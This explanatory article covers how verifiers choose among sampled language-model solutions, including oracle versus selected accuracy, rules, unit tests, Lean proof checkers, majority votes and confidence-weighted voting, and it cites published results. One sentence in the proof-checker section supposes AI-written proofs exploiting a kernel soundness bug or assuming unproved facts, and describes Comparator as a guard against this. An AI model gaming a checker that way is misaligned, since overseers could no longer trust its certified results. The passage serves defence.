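# Parametric and non-parametric verifiers for choosing among sampled language model solutions

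## What does a verifier do with a set of sampled solutions?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each one at random from a probability distribution. The same model can therefore produce different chains of reasoning and different answers to the same mathematics problem. Repeated sampling uses this variation by sending the problem to the model many times, collecting the solutions and returning one of them to the user. The model is called the generator, and the N candidate solutions it produces for one problem form the pool. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also covers a variant in which the candidates come from several models.

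Outside a benchmark, there is usually no answer key for choosing among sampled solutions. A verifier is any procedure that judges these candidates without being given the correct answer. Parametric verifiers are trained on examples of right and wrong solutions. Non-parametric verifiers include test runs, proof checkers, fixed rules and counts of matching answers. When a verifier scores each candidate, the usual procedure is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and returns the one with the highest score. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as ŷ = argmax V(y), where V is the verifier and y ranges over the sampled solutions.

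Suppose a problem's answer must be a multiple of 7, and the correct answer is 42. The generator samples six solutions. Solutions A, B and C answer 36, D and E answer 42, and F answers 49. Picking one of the six at random gives the right answer one time in three. A majority vote does worse, because it returns 36. The multiple-of-7 rule eliminates A, B and C but cannot distinguish 42 from 49, so a random pick among D, E and F is right two times in three. A trained scorer could rank D, F or even A first, depending on what it learned.

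### Oracle accuracy and selected accuracy

Oracle accuracy, also called coverage or pass@N, is the share of problems whose pool holds at least one correct solution. The oracle is an imaginary verifier that recognises a correct solution whenever there is one. Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the system returns a correct solution. The six-solution problem counts as a success for oracle accuracy, because the pool contains the correct solutions D and E, but as a failure for selected accuracy under a majority vote.

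A verifier that only selects can return only solutions the generator has produced. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes generation as determining which solutions are available and verification as determining which one is returned. Selected accuracy therefore cannot exceed oracle accuracy, and the gap between them is the most a better verifier could gain from the same pool.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as coverage, the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects it when one exists. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy and argues that studies should report it separately. Coverage for 100 samples leaves this factor out, so a team shouldn't use it to forecast how often users, who each receive one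 answer, will get a correct one.

Oracle accuracy on a single problem is the probability that the pool contains at least one correct solution. If each of N samples is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1-p)^N, and oracle accuracy is 1-(1-p)^N. With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so a generator that is right only 30% of the time has an oracle accuracy of about 97%. This figure assumes independent samples, and it equals the accuracy of the returned answer only if the verifier is perfect.

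The formula overestimates coverage when p is an average over problems of varying difficulty. Iyengar used samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model released by Meta in 2024, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but the measured solve rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If p is 0.6 on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.3, but no number of samples lifts coverage above 50%. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope because models tend to fail on the same problems. The per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, correlate at 0.80.

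For this reason researchers measure coverage problem by problem. They draw N samples, count the number c that are correct, and work out how likely a random subset of k samples is to contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N−c choose k) / (N choose k)

In the example, N is 6 and c is 2. There are 15 ways to draw two of the six solutions, and six of those pairs contain neither D nor E, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/15, or 60%.

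*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of the gap between coverage and selection. It compared coverage with three ways of selecting from up to 10,000 solutions per problem: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model (a network trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by reward score. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the best selection method only went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Extra samples help coverage more than a majority vote because a correct answer that appears once in a hundred samples adds to coverage but never becomes the most common answer.

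No verifier could fairly be expected to find such rare correct answers if they were lucky guesses at the end of bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked for this by hand on GSM8K, an easier benchmark of grade-school problems. Of 105 chains of reasoning that ended in an answer marked correct, they judged 96 to be sound. At least on the easier problems, then, there was sound reasoning for a better verifier to recognise.

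The results on code look much better. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the share of solved issues rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But the benchmark graded attempts with the same tests that were used to select them, so coverage necessarily equaled the success rate. A deployed system has to find or write its own tests.

More recent work still finds this gap. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a test on 441 hard geometry problems with small open-weight generators. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the selected answer only rose from 37.87% to 37.99%. Conditional selection accuracy, which is selected accuracy divided by coverage, therefore fell from about 63% to 55%. Iyengar proves that if a verifier accepts wrong solutions at a steady rate, selected accuracy stays below a fixed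 ceiling however many samples are drawn.

### Parametric and non-parametric verifiers

A parametric verifier has weights trained to judge solutions. Developers show a network many solutions, or single steps of solutions, labeled right or wrong, and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels. The main examples are outcome reward models, which score whole solutions, and process reward models, which score intermediate steps. Non-parametric verifiers, such as the multiple-of-7 rule, unit tests, proof checkers and majority votes, have no weights trained for judging.

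The distinction matters mainly because the errors have different origins. Emadi observes that a proof checker can certify a formally stated claim and unit tests establish only the behaviours they test, whereas a learned reward model predicts quality and makes errors that may depend on the kind of solution it is scoring. When a rule fails, someone can usually read it and see why, but a trained scorer's fault lies somewhere in its weights or training data and may appear only on solutions unlike the ones it learned from.

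The terms "parametric" and "non-parametric" have no settled use in the literature. In statistics, "non-parametric" usually describes methods that do not fix the form of a distribution in advance, which is unrelated to whether a verifier was trained. *AutoVerifier* (2026) uses the word for a method that improves an answer checker by recording recurring errors and turning them into new rules and code, without changing any model's weights. The resulting checker still passes unresolved cases to a language model.

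Surveys mostly use categories other than parametric and non-parametric. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, sort verifiers into heuristic, discriminative, generative and symbolic. A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly, and a generative one writes out an assessment in words; both are normally parametric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid, where a hybrid might run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety. "Training-free" is another common label, but its meaning varies. It describes the verifier in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey on robot policies, but the generator in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, so there best-of-N with a trained reward model counts as a training-free method.

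Some classifications of verifiers also include procedures that have the correct answer. The "answer checkers" in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) extract a final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Benchmarks are graded this way, and developers use the same method to reward models during training, but it cannot be used to choose among solutions when nobody knows the answer.

A prompted judge is hard to classify as parametric or non-parametric. It is a general language model that receives a problem, a candidate solution and an instruction to assess it. It has billions of weights, but nobody trained them for judging, so under a strict definition it is non-parametric. It behaves more like a trained scorer, though, because its errors also come from training data and can't be worked out by reading a rule. The same difficulty appears in *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu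 and colleagues, 2024). Its text allows for verifiers built on existing models without extra training, while its summary table marks language models as needing it. It is safest to report prompted judges separately and not count their results for either side, particularly as they often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than models fine-tuned for judging, according to Venktesh and colleagues.

The other borderline case is tests that a model writes and a computer runs. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a software issue and write a script of ten tests for it. A candidate repair scored one point for each of these tests it passed, but only if no other candidate did better on the project's existing tests. Otherwise it scored zero. The judging step is non-parametric because it consists of running the tests, but a trained model writes those tests, so its learned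 mistakes can lead to wrong tests and wrong scores.

Jain and colleagues call this verifier execution-based and compare it with an execution-free one, a 14-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to answer YES or NO to whether a repair was correct. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it is fully parametric. The generator solved 34.4% of the issues in a single attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%. Each verifier, used alone, levelled off at around 42 to 43%, a gain of roughly 8 of the 30 possible percentage points. On this evidence, whether the verifier ran the code or only read it mattered less than the shortfall of roughly 22 points that remained with either one.

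### Source, object and output

Much of the confusion over verifier names arises because a single label often describes several properties at once. It helps to separate where the signal comes from, what the verifier judges, and what it outputs. Guan and colleagues make similar distinctions, with separate headings for a verifier's source, granularity, form of result and need for extra training.

| Verifier | Where the signal comes from | What it judges | What comes out |
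|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-of-7 rule | A condition in the problem | Final answer | Accept or reject |
| Majority vote | The other solutions in the pool | Final answer | A count |
| Unit tests | Running the program | Whole solution | Accept or reject, or a count of tests passed |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | Every step of a formal proof | Accept or reject |
| Outcome reward model | Training on labelled solutions | Whole solution | A scalar score |
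| Process reward model | Training on labelled steps | Each step | A scalar score per step |
| Prompted judge | General training and a prompt | Whatever the prompt specifies | Text, a verdict or a score |

The parametric/non-parametric distinction is only about where a verifier's signal comes from. A process reward model and a majority vote also differ in what they evaluate and what they output, so when the process reward model does better in an experiment, we can't tell from that result alone which difference caused the improvement.

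The form of a verifier's output determines what a system can do next. A filter accepts or rejects candidates but does not rank those it accepts. After the multiple-of-7 rule has passed D, E and F, the system still has to choose among them, even if only at random. Emadi calls a component that accepts or rejects candidates a checker and one that picks a single candidate a selector. A scalar score can do both jobs, because a system can accept the candidates that score above a threshold or pick the one with the highest score.

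Even when solutions share a final answer, it matters which part of them the verifier evaluates. Suppose solution E reached 42 through two errors that cancelled out. A majority vote, the multiple-of-7 rule and any benchmark that grades only final answers would all treat D and E the same. An outcome reward model takes the whole of E as input, but its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. A verifier that evaluates individual steps could reject E, and a benchmark that grades only final answers would count that rejection as a mistake.

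## How do rules, tests and proof checkers filter solutions?

In the six-solution example, the multiple-of-7 rule accepts D, E and F but doesn't rank them. If the problem also requires an even answer, a second rule accepts 36 and 42 and rejects 49. Only D and E, the two solutions with the right answer, pass both rules. Filters usually combine this way, by a logical "and", so one failed check removes a candidate.

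With a scalar score, a developer can set a high threshold to let few wrong solutions through, or a low one to reject few right ones. Yes-or-no checks allow this choice only when a system runs many of them and counts the passes, so that it can require ten out of ten or only eight. Counting also breaks some ties between solutions. It makes most sense when some of the checks may be faulty, because a program that fails even one sound test is wrong.

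### Rules about form and content

A format check tests only the form of a solution, such as whether it ends with a number or its output is valid JSON, a standard layout for structured data. A pass means other software can read the answer. A constraint check, such as the multiple-of-7 rule, tests a condition that the problem sets. Any answer that fails is wrong, though some wrong answers may also pass.

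Checking some constraints is enough to show that an answer is correct. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391, multiplying 17 by 23 confirms that they are a solution. Substituting a proposed x into an equation is also enough if the problem asks for one solution. If it asks for all of them, a list with one missing would still pass.

Rules can also produce false negatives, which are correct solutions that the rule rejects. Venktesh and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which mean the same thing but don't match as text. A rule that looks for a number of minutes rejects the first. A developer can add a unit conversion, but then the rule also has to handle "two hours" and "2h". Venktesh and colleagues say this approach doesn't scale, partly because comprehensive rules take time to write. Extra samples don't help if the generator always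 writes its answer in hours, because a rule that only accepts minutes will reject every correct solution.

### Compilers and test runs

The simplest filter for programs is the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. A program that compiles is well formed, and in many languages its parts also exchange the right types of data. But it may still compute the wrong thing, such as sorting a list in the wrong order.

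Tests go further and run the program on chosen inputs, comparing the results with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program behaves correctly on those inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a typical failure on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the benchmark's tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs passed even though they failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

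AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, is the best-known early system to filter programs on a large scale. It attempted programming-contest problems, which normally include a few example inputs with their correct outputs. AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples, which removed about 99% of them. This could still leave thousands of programs, and AlphaCode could submit only ten. Because the filter could not rank the remaining programs, AlphaCode grouped them by their behaviour on further inputs and submitted programs from the largest groups.

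Most programming requests come without examples to test against, so CodeT, published by Bei Chen and colleagues at Microsoft in 2022, has a language model write the tests as well as the programs. A model-written test may be wrong, so rejecting every program that fails one could throw away correct programs. CodeT instead runs all the programs on all the tests and groups the programs that pass exactly the same ones. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. If six programs pass the same three tests and two programs pass the same ten, the groups score 18 and 20, so CodeT returns a program from the second group. On HumanEval, CodeT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

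CodeT computes a scalar score from test runs. Stroebl and colleagues classify it as an imperfect verifier that checks agreement between tests and samples. This agreement can be misleading if the model misreads the task, because it may then write wrong programs and wrong tests that match. Model-written tests can also be too weak to separate good candidates from bad ones, which often happens with repairs to real software.

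### The limit of an imperfect filter

How often will a solution that passes the filter be correct? Take a single problem. Let p be the probability that a sampled solution is correct, f the share of incorrect solutions that the filter accepts (its false-positive rate) and m the share of correct solutions that it rejects (its false-negative rate). Of all samples, a share p(1−m) is correct and accepted, and a share (1−p)f is incorrect and accepted. If the system returns a random survivor, that solution is correct with probability

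p(1−m) / [p(1−m) + (1−p)f]

The formula does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes the filter, but correct and incorrect solutions still pass in the same proportion. This is the fixed ceiling in Iyengar's proof.

Suppose f is 0.05 and m is zero, so the filter catches 95% of wrong solutions and never rejects a right one. With p = 0.3, a random survivor is correct 90% of the time. With p = 0.05, this falls to 51%, because wrong solutions are so common that those the filter misses are almost as numerous as the correct ones. At p = 0.05, ten samples give a coverage of 40%, and the system returns a correct solution 33% of the time. Fifty samples raise coverage to 92% but selected accuracy only to 51%, and more samples will not raise that accuracy further.

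The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Passing a filter multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by (1−m)/f, which is 20 in this example. Halving the false-positive rate doubles those odds. A second filter with the same error rates would raise the 51% to 95%, but only if the two filters err independently. Two test sets that both omit the empty list are not independent, because both will accept a program that crashes only on that input.

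False negatives do less harm. Stroebl and colleagues argue that a system can make up for them by drawing more samples until a correct one passes, but this is fully true only when f is zero. With f = 0.05 and p = 0.3, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the ceiling from 90% to 81%, because wrong solutions then make up a larger share of those that pass.

The ceiling applies to picking at random from the solutions that pass the filter, so a vote or a learned score that picks better than chance can exceed it.

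Wrong solutions that pass do more harm when problems vary in difficulty. Take the earlier generator that solves half of the problems with probability 0.6 and the other half never, and suppose that the system returns nothing when no solution passes. With f = 0.05 and one sample per problem, about 10% of the returned solutions are wrong. As the number of samples grows, a wrong solution eventually passes on every problem the generator never solves, and the share of returned solutions that are wrong rises to 52%. If a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the average score per problem rises from 0.27 with one sample to a peak of 0.37 with three, then falls below zero with enough samples.

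### Testing the limit on code

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, another benchmark of simple programming tasks. They filtered solutions with the benchmarks' original tests, then checked whether the remaining solutions were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and Cohere's Command models.

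Among solutions that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong rose almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy fell. For several models, solutions that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. These models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling, however many samples they draw.

The formula predicts much of the pattern even if the filter catches the same share of wrong programs from every model, because a model with a lower p would still have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass the tests, which may also be true. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably help more than drawing additional samples.

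A second experiment penalized mistakes. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the filter lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no passing solution scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. This is because, as in the mixed-difficulty example, models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

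This result depends on the penalty for a wrong solution. If a wrong solution is no worse than returning nothing, more attempts can only help, although by less and less. The best number of attempts also varied between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could use many more attempts when the penalty was low.

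The set-up favored the filter more than most real uses would, because people had written the tests and the filter had no false negatives. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to introduce some, but left that case for later work. However, the tasks are short and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models solve such tasks far more reliably, and when p is close to 1 the ceiling hardly matters. It still matters on problems that a generator rarely solves, where people most want to use repeated sampling.

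Wrong programs that passed the original tests also tended to have worse style than correct ones. For example, they followed the requested naming conventions less often. Style is a weak signal, but this difference suggests that programs that pass a filter still differ in ways a scorer could use.

### Learning small checks from examples

Developers can also have a language model write the rules. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong. A language model proposes several sets of short Python functions, each of which accepts or rejects an output. The system then improves these sets over 20 rounds. In each round, it picks a promising set and shows a language model some wrong outputs that the set accepted and some right ones that it rejected. The model diagnoses the faults and proposes up to three revised sets. The search rewards accuracy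 and penalises size, and the final sets contain between one and six functions. By default, a set accepts an output only if all its functions accept it, though the model may change this.

The search trains no weights, so the result counts as a non-parametric verifier. But it fits the functions to labelled examples, so they can overfit as a trained model can. A language model also has to extract the functions' inputs from each output, such as the final answer or the equations, and it can make mistakes.

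The labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report F1, a measure out of 100 that takes both false positives and false negatives into account. With GPT-5.4 writing the functions, the search raised F1 as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | First set | Final set | Final set on another generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
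| ComplexFuncBench | Multi-step calls to software tools | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The gains look large partly because the first sets of functions were so poor. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a filter that rejected every output would score 38.8 if F1 is averaged over right and wrong outputs. Three of the five models that wrote functions started at exactly 38.8 on AIME, so their first sets probably rejected everything.

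The final scores are also optimistic, because they are the best of several runs and the search used the same labelled outputs. The last column is a fairer test, showing how the unchanged functions did on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They did nearly as well as before on mathematics and programming, but no better than the first set on ComplexFuncBench. Both generators were given the same problems, so even this test does not show that the functions would work on new ones.

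Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave GPT-4.1 the best functions as tools for checking a draft before answering. Accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Many IFBench instructions concern things that code can check directly. Accuracy on AIME rose from 36.7% to 43.3% (four more problems out of 60). These gains came from revising a draft, and filtering a pool of solutions with the same functions might produce larger or smaller gains.

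### Proof checkers and what they certify

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. In Lean, a widely used proof language, an author writes both the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat such a checker as an oracle. When f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any generator that sometimes produces a proof the checker accepts. Resampling until a proof passes is then a sound strategy, limited only by time and computing power.

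A proof checker certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the claim someone meant to prove. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean uses Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

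That mistake does little damage, since a false statement has no proof and the checker will reject every attempt. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In 2022 OpenAI published a machine-written proof of a school algebra problem, but the formal version had an f where there should have been a g, so the proof was a false positive for the intended problem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), Stanislas Polu of OpenAI agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, and noted that the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

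The same issue now arises on a much larger scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean certificate for every result. This time, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, the company warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

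One day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that proof checking works. A checker would not accept a step with the wrong sign, but there was only one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

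A paper can also have Lean code without having a checked main theorem. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that it was more than that, but a filter that only checked for the presence of code would still accept the paper's main theorem, even though the code proves a different result.

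Human readers have to check whether the remaining formal statements match the papers. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Many of these checks had still not been done a month later, according to a Xena post, though it gives no reason to expect failures.

Proof checkers can also accept invalid proofs. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug that could let it do so, and AI-written code might exploit such a bug or assume something it should have proved. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this. The user supplies a file with the statement to be proved and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks that the submitted solution proves that statement from those axioms. It can also check the proof with a second, separately written kernel.

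Comparator prevents the generator from choosing the wording of the statement, but someone still has to get that wording right, which is a big job for some theorems. The company Axiom recently had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the most intricate of them were correct.

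## When does agreement among samples point to the right answer?

Most questions people ask a language model come without tests to run or a formal statement to prove. A vote can still choose among the solutions, because it only compares them with each other. The best-known version, self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among samples from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that there are usually several valid ways to reach a hard problem's one correct answer, whereas faulty solutions are less likely to agree.

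### Counting final answers

Self-consistency has three steps. The developer first prompts the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, which in the original work meant showing it a few worked examples. The model then produces many solutions by random sampling. Finally, a short program extracts the final answer from each solution, ignores the reasoning and counts:

returned answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

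Here aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise.

In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives only one solution. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. A vote counts both solutions toward 25.

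With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gains came within the first five or ten samples.

The program also has to decide which answers are the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Later systems often compare mathematical answers symbolically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer. Without this step, correct solutions can split their votes between two forms of the same answer and lose to a wrong answer that is always written the same way. Essays and proofs are even harder to compare, because two correct ones rarely share their wording, so each would get a single vote.

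In the six-solution example, the vote picks the wrong answer, 36, and the only sign of the error is that 36 got just half of the votes. On GSM8K, answers with higher agreement were more often correct, so a developer can treat low agreement as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

### What more samples can fix

Suppose the six solutions reflect the generator's true probabilities: 1/2 for 36, 1/3 for 42 and 1/6 for 49. A single sample then gives the correct answer, 42, a third of the time. A vote over 100 samples is right only about 3% of the time, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, and 36 is the most probable answer. A perfect verifier can choose correctly if at least one sample is correct, which is almost certain with 100 samples.

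Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* that, as the number of samples N grows, the accuracy of a vote on a problem approaches 100% only if the correct answer is the most probable one. An answer's probability here is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. With a perfect verifier, best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows whenever the correct answer has any chance of appearing.

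Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of problems for which the correct answer is the model's most probable one. The gap shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. This fits the results of Brown and colleagues, where voting accuracy had levelled off by 100 samples while coverage kept rising.

The correct answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. With a probability of 20% it will still win eventually if every wrong answer has less. What matters is its lead over the runner-up, which also determines how many samples the vote needs. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for this. If there are A possible answers and the most probable one leads by γ, a vote over N samples returns it with probability at least

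1 − (A − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2)

With three answers and a lead of 0.4, the bound guarantees at least a 95% chance of returning the leading answer after 47 samples. With the example's lead of 1/6, the bound requires 266 samples for the same guarantee, although 100 samples actually give about a 97% chance of returning 36. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples the bound requires.

The lead varies between problems, so a fixed N wastes samples on easy ones. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) instead keeps sampling until a statistical test gives strong evidence that the current leader is the generator's most probable answer. Three matching answers may be enough to stop. The test doesn't measure whether that answer is correct, so on the example problem the method would stop sooner and still return 36.

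Making the samples more varied improves coverage more reliably than it improves voting accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues added ideas written by several models to GPT-4o-mini's prompts, which raised coverage on MATH from 73% to 79% with 100 samples. Varied prompts did not consistently improve voting accuracy.

### Programs that behave alike

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so voting on code requires comparing what the programs do. The system runs every program on the same inputs, groups the programs whose outputs all match, and returns one from the largest group. AlphaCode grouped its remaining programs in a similar way. Unlike testing, grouping doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

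*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this on HumanEval+ with one program from each of four models and an average of 24.5 inputs per task. All four programs behaved identically on 147 of the 164 tasks. The chosen program passed the benchmark's tests on 95.2% of those tasks and on 52.9% of the other 17. Agreement was therefore a useful sign of which programs to trust, but the vote's overall pass rate of 90.9% was slightly below the best single model's 93.3%.

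The inputs came from the benchmark, whereas a deployed system would have to produce its own. Poorly chosen inputs can put right and wrong programs in the same group. In the earlier HumanEval task, the program that converted decimals to whole numbers would be grouped with the correct ones if every input were a whole number. Correct programs may also land in different groups when a task allows several correct outputs, such as a list in any order.

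### Votes weighted by the generator's confidence

A plain vote gives every solution equal weight. A system can instead give some solutions more weight, using the probabilities the generator assigns to each possible next token as it writes. This doesn't require training a judge, so the verifier remains non-parametric.

Early attempts to weight votes by the model's own probabilities did not improve accuracy. When Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each PaLM-540B solution by its length-adjusted probability, GSM8K accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted majority vote. The weights made little difference because the solutions had similar probabilities.

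Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, look at the whole probability distribution instead of only the tokens that the model chose. Their measure, self-certainty, is

−(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V·pᵢⱼ)

where n is the length of the solution in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely at every position, and rises as the distributions move away from that.

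They then rank the N solutions by self-certainty and give the one at rank r (N − r + 1)^p votes. Setting p to zero gives every solution one vote, while a very large p in effect selects the solution with the highest self-certainty. In the six-solution example with p = 1, if D and E rank first and second, 42 receives 6 + 5 = 11 votes and 36 receives at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the system returns the right answer, 42.

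With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the ranked vote scored 64.1% at its best setting of p, slightly above the plain vote's 63.4%. Returning the single most confident solution scored 56.7%. The best p changed with the number of samples, so a developer would need problems with known answers to tune it.

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained larger gains by discarding low-confidence solutions. Their method, DeepConf, measures confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very unlikely. An average over a long solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so DeepConf also measures confidence over just the least confident stretches, or over the last 2,048 tokens. It keeps the most confident 10% or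 90% of solutions and takes a weighted vote among them.

The table shows some of their results with 512 samples per problem, as percentages. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The weighted vote uses average confidence, and the last column uses confidence over the final tokens.

| Generator | Benchmark | One attempt | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
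| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting votes by average confidence never changed the accuracy of plain voting by more than 0.4 points in the 14 combinations of model and benchmark that Fu and colleagues list. The large changes came from filtering out less confident solutions. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, the correct answer must have been the most common among the confident solutions on some problems where it was not the most common overall. But the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT by four points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on problems it gets wrong. With only 30 problems, the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts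 to about one problem.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later found less benefit from DeepConf's measures, which hardly changed the result of the plain vote with 128 samples per question. Keeping only the top 10% of samples worked less well in this test, where it left about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiment.

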